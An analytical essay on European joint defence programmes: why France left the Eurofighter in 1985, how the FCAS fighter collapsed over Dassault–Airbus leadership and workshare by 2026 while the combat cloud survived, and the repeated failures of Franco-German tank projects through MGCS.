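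An earlier project with Dassault had collapsed in 1981, partly over leadership and the choice of engine. Michael Heseltine, who became British defence secretary in January 1983, wanted to try again. He thought a national fighter would cost 15 to 20 percent more than a joint one, and expected the five countries to need 800 to 1,000 aircraft between them. Germany insisted on including France. The head of British defence sales was more pessimistic, predicting in July 1983 that the French would ask to lead the design of the airframe and would want an engine based on the M88, which the French company Snecma was developing. He noted that Britain and France had built the Jaguar together under French design leadership, but that France had pulled out of the British-led Tornado.

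The air forces did want different aircraft. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain needed a fighter mainly to shoot down other aircraft, while the French cared more about attacking ground targets and possibly about flying from carriers. The four also wanted at least 14 tons of thrust from the two engines together, which was the maximum for the French because the engine they had in mind could give no more. IRSEM's *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l’Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon* (2025), a note from a French defence institute, similarly reports that the French wanted a lighter aircraft, suitable for carriers, with M88 engines.

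In July 1984 the five defence ministers set the aircraft's empty weight at 9.5 tonnes, using weight as a rough measure of sophistication and cost. British military advisers had thought 10.5 tonnes necessary, and the French had started from 8.5. Four of the countries expected the aircraft to gain another quarter of a tonne during development, but France regarded 9.5 tonnes as a ceiling. In October the five air chiefs signed a common list of performance targets, and by the end of that month the companies had found that no aircraft of 9.5 tonnes could meet them.

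A few hundred kilograms mattered because a fighter can turn more tightly when each square metre of its wing carries less weight. In July 1985, for engines of about 91 kilonewtons each, the British, German, Italian and Spanish companies proposed a wing of 51 square metres and Dassault proposed one of 46.3. At an empty weight of 9.75 tonnes, each square metre would carry 191 kg on the larger wing and 211 kg, or 10 percent more, on the smaller.

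France needed a small aircraft for its carrier *Foch*. The ship's catapult, arresting gear, deck and lifts could handle only an aircraft below 9.75 tonnes, with a wing of 49 square metres and engines of 82 kilonewtons. The other partners replied that the French navy had never signed the common requirement and that industry had instructions to ignore naval needs. They were right about the procedure, but any aircraft flown from the *Foch* still had to meet the ship's limits.

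The French requirements also suited France's commercial interests. Keith Hayward, writing in The Aviation Historian, says France wanted to protect exports of Dassault's existing fighter, the Mirage 2000, and to strengthen Snecma's position in military engines. He also notes that West Germany at first favoured the lighter design, so weight alone does not explain France's isolation.

### Dassault's terms

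Dassault was already working on an experimental fighter, the ACX, which became the Rafale, and wanted the European aircraft to start from it. By February 1985 the company had refused technical discussions with British Aerospace and the other manufacturers, so officials received two designs instead of one. In April Dassault told the German defence minister, Manfred Wörner, that French regulations prevented it from sharing technical information until the governments firmly committed to a project that Dassault would lead. Neither Wörner nor Heseltine believed this, and meeting Dassault's condition would have meant choosing the leader before seeing the design.

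In June France asked for a design office in Paris and a French technical director. The other four countries wanted to share out the senior posts and have an international agency place the contracts, which Dassault opposed as inefficient. Although Britain supported sharing the posts, a cabinet committee had told its negotiators in May to make every effort to win leadership of the engine for Rolls-Royce and to block France on the airframe.

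Britain, France and Germany would each receive 24.5 or 25 percent of the work, leaving about a quarter for Italy and Spain. British Aerospace insisted that each country's share should follow its own orders, with no credit for exports it expected to bring in. This condition was aimed at Dassault, which had sold about 1,500 Mirages abroad. The French defence minister, Charles Hernu, appeared to accept 24.5 percent, but on 23 July the French representative reopened the question. The EurAsian Times' *France Is An Unreliable Partner?* repeats a popular claim that France demanded 46 percent. Ritchie's account of the July talks does not include this figure, and British officials, who carefully recorded French offences, are unlikely to have left it out.

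By then the two sides had moved closer on engine thrust. Germany was proposing 89 to 90 kilonewtons and France had come up to 86 or 87, a gap of about 3 percent. They still disagreed about the wing. In the spring Heseltine had doubted that a quarter of a tonne should decide the project's fate. If performance had been the only obstacle, ministers could probably have split the remaining difference, as they had before. They could not split the leadership in the same way, because Dassault would either direct the design or work under rules that gave its rivals an equal say.

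A French historical article, *L’European Fighter Aircraft* (2010), puts more weight on the failure to harmonise military requirements and on the tension between national sovereignty and European cooperation. Air Data News' *Dassault’s stance on FCAS echoes 1980s dispute that led to Rafale* says France withdrew to preserve the independence of its fighter industry. These explanations largely overlap, because a light aircraft with a modest engine suited the French navy, and French companies were already developing such an aircraft and engine.

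Germany had the deciding role. Chancellor Helmut Kohl placed a very high priority on relations with France, and in July he sent Wörner to Paris to seek a deal among all five countries. The German air force and German industry preferred to go ahead with the other three. When the national armaments directors met in Turin on 1 August, the German director had authority to sign without France, and early on 2 August Germany, Britain and Italy agreed to proceed. Spain joined in September.

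President François Mitterrand was unhappy with the result. In October he wrote to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, proposing that the countries' industries take part in both fighters. His partners asked for details several times, and the idea lapsed in 1986.

### Two aircraft instead of one

The Eurofighter partners continued to quarrel after France left. In January 1986 the companies reported that an aircraft meeting the full requirement would weigh 10.5 tonnes, not the 9.75 agreed in Turin, and the German armaments director warned that Germany might find the programme unacceptable. Two years later the partners settled on a target of 9.75 tonnes and a contractual maximum of 10. They also disagreed until 1990 about the radar. Germany wanted a cheaper one based on an American model it had already chosen for its Phantom fighters, while Britain wanted a new European one.

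These arguments resembled the ones with France, but none of the four could realistically have built a fighter alone. Because France could, it had less reason to give way, and Ritchie says British officials recognised at the time how much this strengthened its bargaining position.

Fair return also caused problems for the Eurofighter when countries cut their orders. According to Hansard's *European Fighter Aircraft* (1987), Britain and Germany would each receive 33 percent of the development work, Italy 21 percent and Spain 13 percent. Production work would follow the number of aircraft each country ordered. When the Cold War ended, all four countries cut their orders, and Germany reduced its own from 250 aircraft to 140. Its share of production should have fallen to about 24 percent, but the German government refused to give up so much work. Partly to keep the factories that made the aircraft,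 it agreed in January 1996 to buy another 40, which brought its share to 29 percent.

In 1985 the estimate for Britain's planned 250 aircraft was £7 billion. In 2011 the British National Audit Office expected development, production and upgrades to reach £22.9 billion, and the whole programme, including operating costs, £37 billion. Inflation explains part of the increase. The first delivery to the Royal Air Force, in 2003, came 54 months late. It is hard to say how much of the increase and the delay resulted from cooperation. Ritchie has no doubt that working with partners caused delays and raised costs, but he does not calculate whether the extra cost cancelled out the savings Heseltine had promised.

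By June 2026 the four countries had built 611 Eurofighters on four assembly lines, and orders had reached 769. Austria, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had ordered 163 of them, and Turkey had ordered more recently. Germany had ordered 201 and received 143. France developed the Rafale without a partner, after approaching Spain in 1987 and again in 1988. Dassault has built 316 Rafales. Foreign customers for the Rafale include Egypt and India, and Qatar bought both the Rafale and the Eurofighter. Heseltine warned in 1985 that European industry would "waste 20 years competing with similar aircraft in the same markets", and the competition has now lasted about 40 years.

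There are more Eurofighters than Rafales, but France got an aircraft that carries its nuclear weapons and flies from its carrier, and no partner could object to either. After the split, Dassault designed and sold a modern fighter on its own, while the German and Spanish companies that later became part of Airbus built theirs in a consortium with no member in charge. When their governments brought them together again in 2017, Dassault and Airbus could each cite an aircraft in service as evidence that its method worked.

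### Packages and prime contractors

President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched FCAS in July 2017. According to Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026), one of its purposes was to create an aircraft to complement or compete with the American F-35. The new fighter, accompanied by drones and a combat cloud, would replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter around 2040. Press reports usually value the whole project at about €100 billion.

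This time the governments tried to settle leadership at the start, with France leading FCAS and Germany leading the European long-endurance drone and MGCS, the future tank. According to the French Senate's 2020 report *The FCAS's Political and Industrial Stages*, the DGA placed the contracts for all the partners. Each main work package, or "pillar", had a prime contractor and a main partner with more rights than an ordinary subcontractor. The first research contract, phase 1A, was worth €155 million, shared equally between France and Germany.

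| Work package | Prime contractor | Main partner | Approximate share of phase 1A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Dassault (France) | Airbus (Germany) | €90 million |
| Engine | Safran (France) | MTU (Germany) | €18 million |
| Accompanying drones | Airbus (Germany) | MBDA (several countries) | €20 million |
| Combat cloud | Airbus (Germany) | Thales (France) | €15 million |

Several companies shared the lead on a further package, for simulation and overall coherence. Germany and France led equal numbers of the packages in the table, but the fighter alone received 58 percent of the money.

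The governments chose the prime contractors on the "best athlete" principle, under which a company would lead in the field where it had already proved its skill rather than one where it hoped to gain new skills. The costs and schedule of the A400M transport aircraft had run out of control, and the governments wanted one firm clearly responsible for each part this time. The principle is sensible for building an aircraft quickly, but a country that has never led a fighter programme won't learn to do so by joining this one, even if it pays half the cost.

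The Senate report also shows how politics compromised the principle. Dassault and Airbus had agreed between themselves in 2018 that Dassault would get the fighter and Airbus the "system of systems", meaning the fighter, drones and network together. At first people understood Airbus's role to cover the whole project, but the 2020 structure made it one package among several, so Airbus could reasonably feel that its role had shrunk.

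The engine companies reached their own compromise. The governments had chosen Safran, Snecma's successor, to lead, with MTU as its partner, and German industry objected. The resulting talks delayed the demonstrator contract for months. Safran kept overall design and integration of the engine, along with its hottest parts, including the combustion chamber. MTU took the compressors and the low-pressure turbine and led on support services. They also planned a 50-50 joint company to hold the contracts. They could divide the engine because they had long specialised in different parts and had worked together for two decades. Dassault and Airbus, by contrast, both considered themselves builders of complete fighters.

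### From a half to a third

Spain formally joined in June 2019. The Spanish electronics company Indra became prime contractor for the sensors, and Airbus's Spanish branch received work on the fighter and on stealth. Spain brought money and a third air force, but its entry changed the balance among the partners on the fighter.

With two countries paying equally, Dassault and Airbus could each expect half the work on the fighter. With Spain as a third equal partner, and each country wanting work in proportion to its payment, each would get a third. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so it would have two-thirds, and Dassault, the prime contractor, would direct a partner with twice its own share. Germany considered this an ordinary fair return because German and Spanish taxpayers were paying separately, while Dassault saw a single rival with most of the work.

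The companies also disagreed about sharing technical knowledge. France feared that it would lose its lead in combat aircraft if it passed on what Dassault had learned over decades. Second Line of Defense's *Coalition of the Unwilling* explains that Airbus hoped to learn more about building fighters from the partnership. Stealth was particularly sensitive. Airbus had been working since 2010 on a secret project for the German defence ministry that tested ways to make aircraft less visible to radar and other sensors, and Dassault had flown its own stealth drone, Neuron. In 2020 the partners still did not trust each other enough to share what they knew.

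Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, told the French Senate in March 2021 that he had a "plan B". Two months later, after the governments had announced that the project would continue, he said there was no agreement on the budget or on intellectual property. The companies finished phase 1A early in 2022 but did not sign the contracts for phase 1B, which paid for more research and design, until December. The partners never agreed to start phase 2, which would have produced a flyable aircraft.

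### Equal payers and a single architect

Dassault wanted authority over design decisions. Euronews (2026) summarises its case as a claim to know how to develop a combat aircraft "from A to Z". The argument is serious because almost every decision on a fighter affects several others. For example, if an air force wants a weapons bay half a metre longer to fit a longer missile, the air intakes have to move outwards, which changes both the airflow to the engines and the aircraft's reflection on enemy radar. Someone has to decide whether the longer missile is worth the loss of stealth. If the firm making the intakes can refuse the change, the question goes to a committee, then to the procurement agencies and perhaps to ministers, while a thousand engineers wait.

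Trappier wanted the last word on such technical questions, and Tran (2025) reports in *How to Manage the New Fighter Project* that he also called for a prime contractor with clear leadership, instead of a system that gave work to subcontractors according to national funding. He offered Neuron as the model, because Dassault had led companies from six countries that had understood and accepted its leadership. But Neuron is a weak precedent for FCAS because it was a demonstrator, with no production work to divide and no fleet for the partners to maintain over forty years.

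Airbus answered that a project of this size required a more balanced partnership. Germany and Spain would pay for most of the fighter, and could not easily explain to their parliaments why a French company should decide which of their factories received work. They also needed enough knowledge to modify and repair the aircraft later. Airbus could cite the Eurofighter as proof that roughly equal partners can build a fighter, although Dassault could reply by pointing to its delays, its four assembly lines and the long argument over its radar.

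The two cases are partly compatible. The partners could have given Dassault the final say on technical decisions and still guaranteed each country a share of the work and written rights to the knowledge it needed to maintain the aircraft. Dassault objected to guaranteed shares because a leader that cannot choose or replace its suppliers has limited control over cost and quality. Airbus had little reason to trust a leader that was also its competitor. A promise looser than a guaranteed share would have left Germany and Spain dependent on Dassault's goodwill for work they had already paid for.

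In July 2025, media reported that the French side wanted 80 percent of the work. The Aviationist's *Dassault Seeks 80% of FCAS Workshare to Get the Delayed Program Moving* (2025) attributed the demand to Dassault. Shephard Media's *France pushes for 80% workshare as FCAS programme nears critical development stage* attributed it to France, citing a German defence website's unnamed sources. The reports do not make fully clear whether the figure applied to the fighter or to all of FCAS. Trappier denied the demand on 22 July, saying, "We are not asking for 80 pct of work," according to Tran's report.

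Despite the denial, a French official may have suggested the number without Dassault making a formal claim. If the three governments paid one euro each, an 80 percent share would send €2.40 to French companies and leave 30 cents each for German and Spanish ones. No German government could have asked the Bundestag to approve that. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had already said he wanted to keep to the existing agreement. As with the 46 percent figure in the 1980s, reports of an extreme French demand circulated widely without anyone in France confirming them, and many people in Germany found them believable.

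Maulny, a French defence researcher quoted in Second Line of Defense's *From Fighter to Cloud*, blames the governments for combining an equal division of responsibilities with French leadership in 2017 without asking whether that could work. He thinks they should have given Dassault a larger share of the fighter to reflect its expertise. This might have satisfied Dassault, but Germany would then have wanted a larger share of something else, and no other package was nearly as big.

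### The end of the fighter

The air forces also needed different aircraft, as they had in the 1980s. France wanted one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier. Germany has no carrier and no nuclear weapons of its own, and it had already decided to buy F-35s to carry American nuclear bombs. Merz said in 2026 that the partners could not continue the project unless they resolved this difference. He also asked whether Germany would still need a new crewed fighter.

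A carrier aircraft needs stronger landing gear and a stronger airframe, and both add weight. An air force that flies only from runways would carry that extra weight on every flight without benefiting from it. The countries had known about this difference since 1983, so it can't fully explain why the second programme failed when it did. But it made each side less willing to give way on leadership. Germany might have put up with Dassault if it had badly wanted that particular aircraft.

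In October 2025 the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, publicly threatened to end the project. By November the partners were considering keeping only the combat cloud, according to a Financial Times report cited in Second Line of Defense's *An Update on FCAS* (2025). Vautrin, the French armed forces minister, said that month that Germany did not currently have the capacity to build a fighter. Mediation between the companies failed early in 2026. In May Airbus told the German broadcaster DW that it was open to two separate fighters. DW's *Why are Europe's biggest defense projects in trouble?* (2026) quotes Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, as saying that the deadlock over one pillar should not endanger the rest.

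Macron and Merz discussed the project at a summit in Montenegro in early June and saw no prospect of ending the deadlock. Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, broke the news on 8 June, citing two German officials. A longer version of the report, published by Euronext under the same title, says Merz advised Macron to stop. Macron's office said the two leaders regretted the companies' failure to agree.

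Both governments thus blamed industry. Pistorius said that "our hands were tied" (Noll, 2026, *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma*). Blaming industry is too generous to the governments, which were the only customers for the aircraft, had designed the division of work, and could have changed the shares or the leadership at any time. However, they could not order a privately controlled French company to teach its competitor how to build fighters and expect it to do so willingly. Cédric Perrin, who chairs the French Senate's defence committee, told Noll that the two countries had moved from "diverging ambitions to competing ambitions". His description fits the fighter well, because by 2026 each country was thinking about an aircraft industry of its own.

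### The cloud that stayed

The governments kept the combat cloud, the network through which aircraft, drones and other systems share data. A German official told the news agency AFP that the cloud had been the real core of FCAS, and compared it to a nervous system (*France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, 2026). That description was convenient for the governments, which abandoned the fighter the same day. Rinke's European source called the arrangement a face-saving solution, under which the remaining parts would keep the name FCAS and Macron would not have to declare the whole project dead.

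The cloud could survive the end of the joint fighter. Christian Mölling, a German defence analyst, told DW that Europe depends heavily on the United States in this field. The cloud is also easier to share than a fighter. France and Germany would have to agree on whether a joint fighter has the strengthened landing gear needed for carriers, but two different aircraft can exchange the same message. Airbus had led the cloud work from the beginning, with Thales as its partner, so Dassault's leadership was not in dispute there. Grosswald's *Germany and France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years* reports that both companies are continuing the work with Indra, and that the joint engine company also kept working while the airframe was stalled.

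France and Germany promised a European collaborative combat standard at Nörvenich in July. It is to cover fighters, drones that fight alongside them and other unmanned aircraft, according to the conclusions of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council. The governments want a secure framework with an open and modular architecture, shared interfaces and, where possible, common technical solutions. Il Foglio's *Macron and Merz are giving it another go* (2026) describes this as an attempt to rescue the digital side of FCAS.

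A standard is more limited than a common cloud. It specifies what a message has to contain and what it means, and engineers can then write their own software. Suppose a French Rafale tracks an enemy aircraft flying at 300 metres per second and, two seconds after the radar measurement, sends the enemy's position to a German drone. The Rafale's computer marks the message with the time of the measurement. If the drone's computer treats this as the time of sending, the drone will look for the enemy 600 metres from where it is. The standard has to settle what the time mark means, how the sender reports its uncertainty, and whether the Rafale's pilot may give orders to a German drone at all. Engineers can answer the first two questions fairly quickly, but governments have to decide the third.

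France and Germany described the standard as covering "all European air systems", but they can bind only themselves. Britain and Italy are developing a different fighter with Japan, called GCAP. The plan discussed in November 2025 would have let French, German and Spanish aircraft connect to the GCAP fighter. That would require Britain, Italy and Japan to accept the same interfaces or pay for translation software. The July text sets no deadline and names no agency to write the standard.

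Both countries are meanwhile spending on their own systems. According to Tran (2026), in *After the Fighter, the Tank*, France has set aside €628 million in its 2027 budget for the F5, an upgraded version of the Rafale. Up to €3 billion could follow for orders. The work would also provide technology for the French fighter that is to replace the joint one. In August the Indian defence ministry told a parliamentary committee that it was in talks to join the French-led programme to build this fighter.

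Germany has begun with the software. According to hartpunkt, a German project called Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus is built around MissionOSBw, the operating system whose source code Helsing gave to the procurement office in November. The project's name carries over the FCAS idea of a fighter as one element in a network. The German state now has the source code for this part of the system, but it never gained comparable access to Dassault's technical knowledge. Software is only part of the difficulty of building a fighter aircraft.

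Both projects make the timing of the common standard more important. Tran reports that France could launch the F5 work in December 2026 if parliament passes the budget. Dassault's engineers would then start deciding how the Rafale communicates with its drones, while the German office and its suppliers build on MissionOSBw. If the governments take two or three years to define the standard, each side will have finished its own interfaces and will prefer a standard that lets it keep them.

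## Joint battle tanks, 1957 to 2026

France and Germany have tried three times to develop a battle tank together. The first two attempts left them with separate tanks. In the third, the Main Ground Combat System (MGCS), Germany would lead on the tank in exchange for French leadership on the FCAS fighter. In October 2026 France's most senior officer told parliament that Germany had left the tank project. The next day both countries' defence ministers said the project was continuing.

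### The trials of 1963

In the late 1950s the French and West German armies relied heavily on American tanks and wanted something lighter. The two countries agreed in 1957 to develop a common tank of about 30 tonnes with a 105 mm gun, and Italy joined a year later. Shaped-charge weapons, which pierce armour with a jet of metal, seemed able to defeat any protection a tank could carry, so the armies readily agreed to favour speed and firepower over thick armour. The plan was for French and German engineers to build rival prototypes, which the armies would test side by side before adopting the better one.

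France and West Germany held the trials in 1963, and each country kept its own design. West Germany had settled on a British gun, while France had developed one that fired an unusual shaped-charge shell. The French government was also paying for nuclear weapons and wanted to postpone tank production, but West Germany expected to be the battlefield and wanted tanks at once. President Charles de Gaulle was loosening France's ties to NATO, which gave Bonn another reason not to depend on French plans. The German prototype became the Leopard 1, which Italy later bought, and the French one became the AMX-30.

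The contest could produce a shared tank only if the losing side accepted the result. By 1963 each government had paid for a working tank of its own, and adopting the other's would have left its engineers and factories with much less work. The trials could establish that one tank accelerated faster and the other weighed less, but not how much extra weight the faster acceleration justified, so each army had grounds for preferring its own tank.

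### A partner with a new tank

The second attempt began in February 1980, when the two defence ministers agreed to develop a tank for the 1990s. France needed a successor to the AMX-30 by about 1990. The German army had no such need, as it had only begun to receive the Leopard 2 in 1979. Members of the Bundestag saw little reason to pay to replace it so soon, and German manufacturers preferred to sell the Leopard 2. The two sides also disagreed about the design. They gave up in 1982, and France developed the Leclerc alone.

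The Leclerc is a good tank, but only France and the United Arab Emirates bought it new, about 800 between them. German industry and its licensees have built more than 3,500 Leopard 2s for about twenty armies. By 2017 France had not produced a new tank for nearly a decade, while Germany had an active tank industry and many customers. The "best athlete" principle, which had put Dassault in charge of the fighter, therefore favoured Germany to lead the tank project.

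### German hulls and French guns

In 2015 the German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann (KMW) merged with Nexter, the French state-owned manufacturer of armoured vehicles, to form KNDS. According to Warsight's *German government to acquire a 50% stake in KNDS* (2026), the families that had controlled KMW held half of the new company through Wegmann Holding, and the French state held the other half through GIAT Industries.

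KMW and Nexter complemented each other. KMW built the Leopard 2 but bought its gun from another German company, Rheinmetall, while Nexter made its own tank guns but no longer had a tank in production. A joint tank with a German hull and a French gun would have given each firm the work it did best.

In 2018 KNDS showed a tank with a Leclerc turret on a Leopard 2A7 hull, which it called the European Main Battle Tank. A revised version with a 120 mm gun followed in 2022 and one with a 140 mm gun in 2024. These were demonstrators, and KNDS could build them quickly because it used parts it already made and did not need the French and German governments to agree on a requirement.

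The governments planned MGCS as a more ambitious project, in which crewed tanks would fight alongside uncrewed vehicles. The system would replace the Leclerc and the Leopard 2 between 2040 and 2045. Germany became the lead nation in 2018, and the two countries were to split the cost and the work equally.

The armies wanted different vehicles from the start. Ulrike Franke, a defence researcher whom Noll cites, says that the Germans put maximum protection and firepower first, to defend NATO's eastern flank, while the French have favoured lighter tanks that they can fly to a crisis. The gap was wider than in 1957, when both armies wanted a light tank.

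### Rheinmetall comes in

KNDS was originally supposed to lead the industrial work. Germany then pushed through Rheinmetall's participation, with strong political backing at home. According to Noll, the French thought this upset the project's balance of power.

The problem of dividing the work resembled that of the fighter after Spain joined. If KMW, Nexter and Rheinmetall had each taken a third, German firms would have had two-thirds of the work. The governments avoided this by keeping each country's share at half, so KMW and Rheinmetall had to split the German half. Rheinmetall's entry therefore cost KMW more money than it cost Nexter.

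Nexter was the obvious supplier of the main gun until Rheinmetall, which also makes tank guns, joined the project. The tank needed only one main gun, and the two companies offered competing designs. Rheinmetall's was a 130 mm weapon, and Nexter's was a 140 mm weapon called ASCALON.

The size of the gun affects the tank's loading machinery, turret and weight. A larger round carries more energy but takes up more room. A 140 mm round has a cross-section 16 percent larger than a 130 mm one, so if the rounds were equally long, a magazine that held 22 of the smaller size would hold only 19 of the larger. Engineers could have settled on either gun, but the losing company would probably have had to leave the large tank gun business for a generation.

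Rheinmetall also had an alternative to the joint project. In 2022 it unexpectedly presented its own tank, the Panther KF51, at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris. Noll considers this a rational business decision but says it reduced the pressure on the partners to compromise. Dassault similarly reduced the pressure in the joint fighter project when it spoke of a "plan B".

### Eight packages

The defence ministers had to keep reassuring people that they remained committed to the tank, and did so again in September 2023 (Ruitenberg, 2023, *France, Germany remain committed to new tank, defense ministers say*). Pistorius described work on an upgraded Leopard 2 as an industry initiative.

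In April 2024 France and Germany signed an agreement that divided MGCS into eight work packages. Germany was the lead nation for the whole system but would lead alone on only two packages, the chassis and protection. France would lead on the sensors and the secondary weapons, and the two countries would share the remaining four: the main gun with its turret, communications, simulation and support.

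This division was more even than the one for FCAS, partly because the ministers left the hardest decision, the choice of gun, open. 凤凰网's *欧洲新一代主战坦克项目似乎“死而复生”？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by Politico, says that each side was to develop its own gun before comparative tests, and that this went against the project's original purpose of avoiding duplicate work. France and Germany had used the same method in 1963. As before, each country would have paid for a working product before the tests began, and the tests could not determine how much extra weight a more powerful gun was worth.

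Thales, the French electronics group, joined the project, which also evened out the number of French and German companies. In April 2025 the partners set up a project company in Cologne, before negotiating with the two governments (Sprenger, 2025, *‘Eurotank’ firms form joint venture before talks with Germany, France*). Rheinmetall, Thales and the German and French branches of KNDS each held a quarter. KNDS was therefore split into two national shareholders, although it had been formed by a merger so that it could speak for both countries' tank builders.

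Outside MGCS, KNDS's German branch and Rheinmetall were meanwhile heading another joint venture, MARTE, to study a future European tank. Shephard Media's *What does Germany’s new tank joint venture mean for MGCS?* says the venture raised many questions about tank development in Europe.

### Twenty-five million euros

In October 2025 Macron and Merz told their defence ministers to review MGCS and decide by the end of the year whether to continue it. According to Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026*, the governments never disclosed the result. In April 2026 Vautrin, the French armed forces minister, told parliament that the project was running about ten years late and that France would launch an "intermediate" tank in the meantime. Opposition deputies proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that would have ended French participation in MGCS and started work on a national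 tank.

Little had happened by June, when Armin Papperger, the head of Rheinmetall, said that the companies had received only €25 million so far, according to *German defence giant warns on future of European tank*, an AFP report on Space War. That is less than €3 million a year since 2017, and about a sixth of the value of the first research contract for FCAS. Papperger also said that France was considering less than half the budget it had planned. A French government source answered that the project remained important to both countries, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Papperger had a rival tank to sell, but nobody seems to have disputed the €25 million figure.

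Germany was spending some money on components. Rolls-Royce (2026) announced a contract to develop an MGCS drive system of more than 1,400 kilowatts, with a new engine from its German mtu brand and a transmission from the German company ZF. The contract shows that some engineers were still working on a heavy vehicle, but an engine of that kind could also go into a purely German tank.

The delay hurt France more than Germany. The Leclerc is due to leave service in 2037 or 2038, and France has no other tank in production, while Germany can keep ordering new Leopards. The two countries faced almost the same mismatch in 1980, when France needed a tank within ten years and Germany had just bought one.

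KNDS presented a candidate for the French interim tank, CAPINT, at Eurosatory on 15 June, a week after news broke that the joint fighter programme was over. Großwald's *KNDS Launches the CAPINT Interim Tank as MGCS Funding Comes Into Doubt* describes a tank with a hull derived from the Leopard 2A8, an uncrewed turret and the French ASCALON gun. Germany was also preparing an interim tank, the Leopard 3, and Italy exhibited one from Leonardo and Rheinmetall at the same show.

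CAPINT is the closest the two countries have come to a common tank, although it is a company's offer for a French national programme. France can accept the German hull fairly easily because it owns half of the firm that makes the hull. But Shephard Media warns that an interim tank may become permanent. The Leclerc will have served for about 45 years when it retires. If CAPINT arrived in 2037 and lasted only 35 years, the French army would not need another tank until 2072.

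### Did Germany leave?

German officials changed their description of MGCS during the summer. On the day KNDS showed CAPINT, the defence ministry in Berlin said the two countries would develop MGCS in a "platform-independent" way, and a spokesperson left open whether there would still be a joint tank. At Nörvenich in July, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council agreed on a programme to research "an approach for collaborative combat" and bring it to a proof of concept. The results should suit both crewed and uncrewed tracked vehicles. The council did not promise to build a vehicle or set a date for one.

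On 8 October General Fabien Mandon, the French chief of defence staff, told the National Assembly's defence committee that "the Germans have withdrawn from the project". Tran reports that Mandon called the withdrawal bad news for industry but not a complete failure, because officers from the two armies had spent several years working out what a future tank should be like. Shortly before midnight Mandon's office published a clarification.

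Pistorius and Vautrin visited a defence site near Bordeaux together the next day. Pistorius told reporters that MGCS was neither finished nor abandoned and that nobody had stopped it, according to Boursorama's *Char du futur franco-allemand* (2026). Vautrin called it the cornerstone of the two countries' cooperation on land systems. A German agency report, *Paris und Berlin wollen Panzerprojekt MGCS weiter vorantreiben* (2026), said MGCS might continue in a reduced form.

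Mandon and the ministers can both be right if they mean different things by MGCS. Mandon was talking about a tank that both armies would buy, and the German government had started a national study on replacing the Leopard 2. The ministers were defending a programme of the same name that still includes joint research. Mandon's account fits the July agreement better than the ministers' reassurances do on the question that matters to the two armies, which is whether they will drive the same vehicle. He was answering to the committee on the 2027 defence budget and had little to gain from embarrassing his own minister. The ministers had good reason to play the matter down, since Germany's president was on a state visit to Paris that day and the joint fighter programme had collapsed four months earlier.

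His remark is less reliable about who was to blame. In June the talk had been of a French withdrawal, and France had announced its interim tank before the German ministry began to speak of platform independence. Warsight quotes an October statement in which the French government called what industry was offering "incompatible with the replacement of current tanks", probably referring to the timetable. Großwald's *Germany Has Left the MGCS Tank, France's Chief of Defence Staff Says* (2026) reports that Paris now expects MGCS in service only in the late 2040s, about ten years after the last Leclerc retires. By then each government had made arrangements that let it do without a joint tank, and it matters little which of them stopped first.

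### What a land combat cloud would keep

French and German officials now talk of a land combat cloud, a network that would link the two armies' vehicles as the air combat cloud links aircraft. Tran writes that defence specialists see it as a plan B. According to 凤凰网, Mandon told the deputies that cooperation would focus on connectivity, collaborative combat, automation and robotics. The July text similarly lists a mission system for collaborative combat, autonomous driving and sensor technology.

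This would keep three of the eight packages of 2024 at least partly joint: communications, much of the sensor work and probably simulation. Automated driving, which was part of the chassis package, would also stay joint. Each country would handle the chassis itself, the turret, the gun and the armour separately.

In collaborative combat, vehicles share sightings of the enemy and divide the targets. Suppose a German uncrewed vehicle drives ahead of two tanks, one French and one German, and its camera detects two enemy tanks behind a farm. Without a network, both crews may wait until they see the nearer enemy tank and then both fire at it, while the other fires back. Networked software can assign one target to each crew and turn each turret in the right direction before the enemy comes into view.

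This can work between tanks of different designs. A Leopard 3 and a CAPINT could both meet a standard that keeps position errors small enough for the gunner to find the target. If the reported position of a target two kilometres away is wrong by 20 metres, the turret will point about 0.6 degrees to one side. A gunner whose sight covers three degrees will still see the target and can aim by eye. An error of 200 metres would put the target almost six degrees off, well outside the sight's view. As with the air combat standard, the governments would still have to decide who may give orders to whose robots.

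The network would save much less money than a common tank. In an invented example, a new tank costs €6 billion to develop, Germany wants 400 tanks and France wants 200. If they share one design, development adds €10 million to the price of each tank. If each country develops its own at the same cost, development adds €15 million to the price of a German tank and €30 million to that of a French one. France therefore has more to lose from separate designs, unless it uses a German hull, as it would with CAPINT.

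Separate guns could even undo some of the existing cooperation. The Leclerc and the Leopard 2 both fire 120 mm ammunition made to a NATO standard. If France later moved to 140 mm and Germany to 130 mm, a French unit running out of shells could not use German ones, even if the combat cloud showed it the nearest German supply truck.

A land cloud may also be less useful between allies than an air cloud. Aircraft from several countries often fly on the same mission, but tanks normally fight in companies and battalions from one army. French crews would mostly share targets with other French crews, which France can do without Germany. The two armies work together more often at brigade and division level, where headquarters use command software such as Arcadia. To be useful there, the land cloud would have to connect with any digital backbone that results from the July clause, and the governments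 have not explained how the two projects relate.

### A tank for a fighter

France led the fighter programme, FCAS, and Germany led the tank programme, MGCS. This exchange of leadership was supposed to help keep both programmes going. A German government that disliked French control of the fighter could point to its own control of the tank, and a government thinking of leaving one programme would have to consider what it might lose in the other. Macron repeatedly warned, however, that if FCAS failed, MGCS could fail too.

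The exchange of leadership helped to start both programmes, because in 2017 neither government could easily have told its parliament that the other country would lead on everything. It may also have made the governments slower to abandon the programmes. The tank programme survived for nine years on €25 million, which suggests that someone valued it for reasons other than its progress.

Linking the tank and fighter programmes was a weak deterrent to leaving either one, because each country led the programme it could most easily manage alone. France had already built the Rafale without Germany, and Germany was selling its own tank to much of Europe. When Germany gave up on the joint fighter, the obvious French reprisal was to give up on the joint tank, but that would have hurt France more than Germany, because France needed a new tank sooner and had no production line for one.

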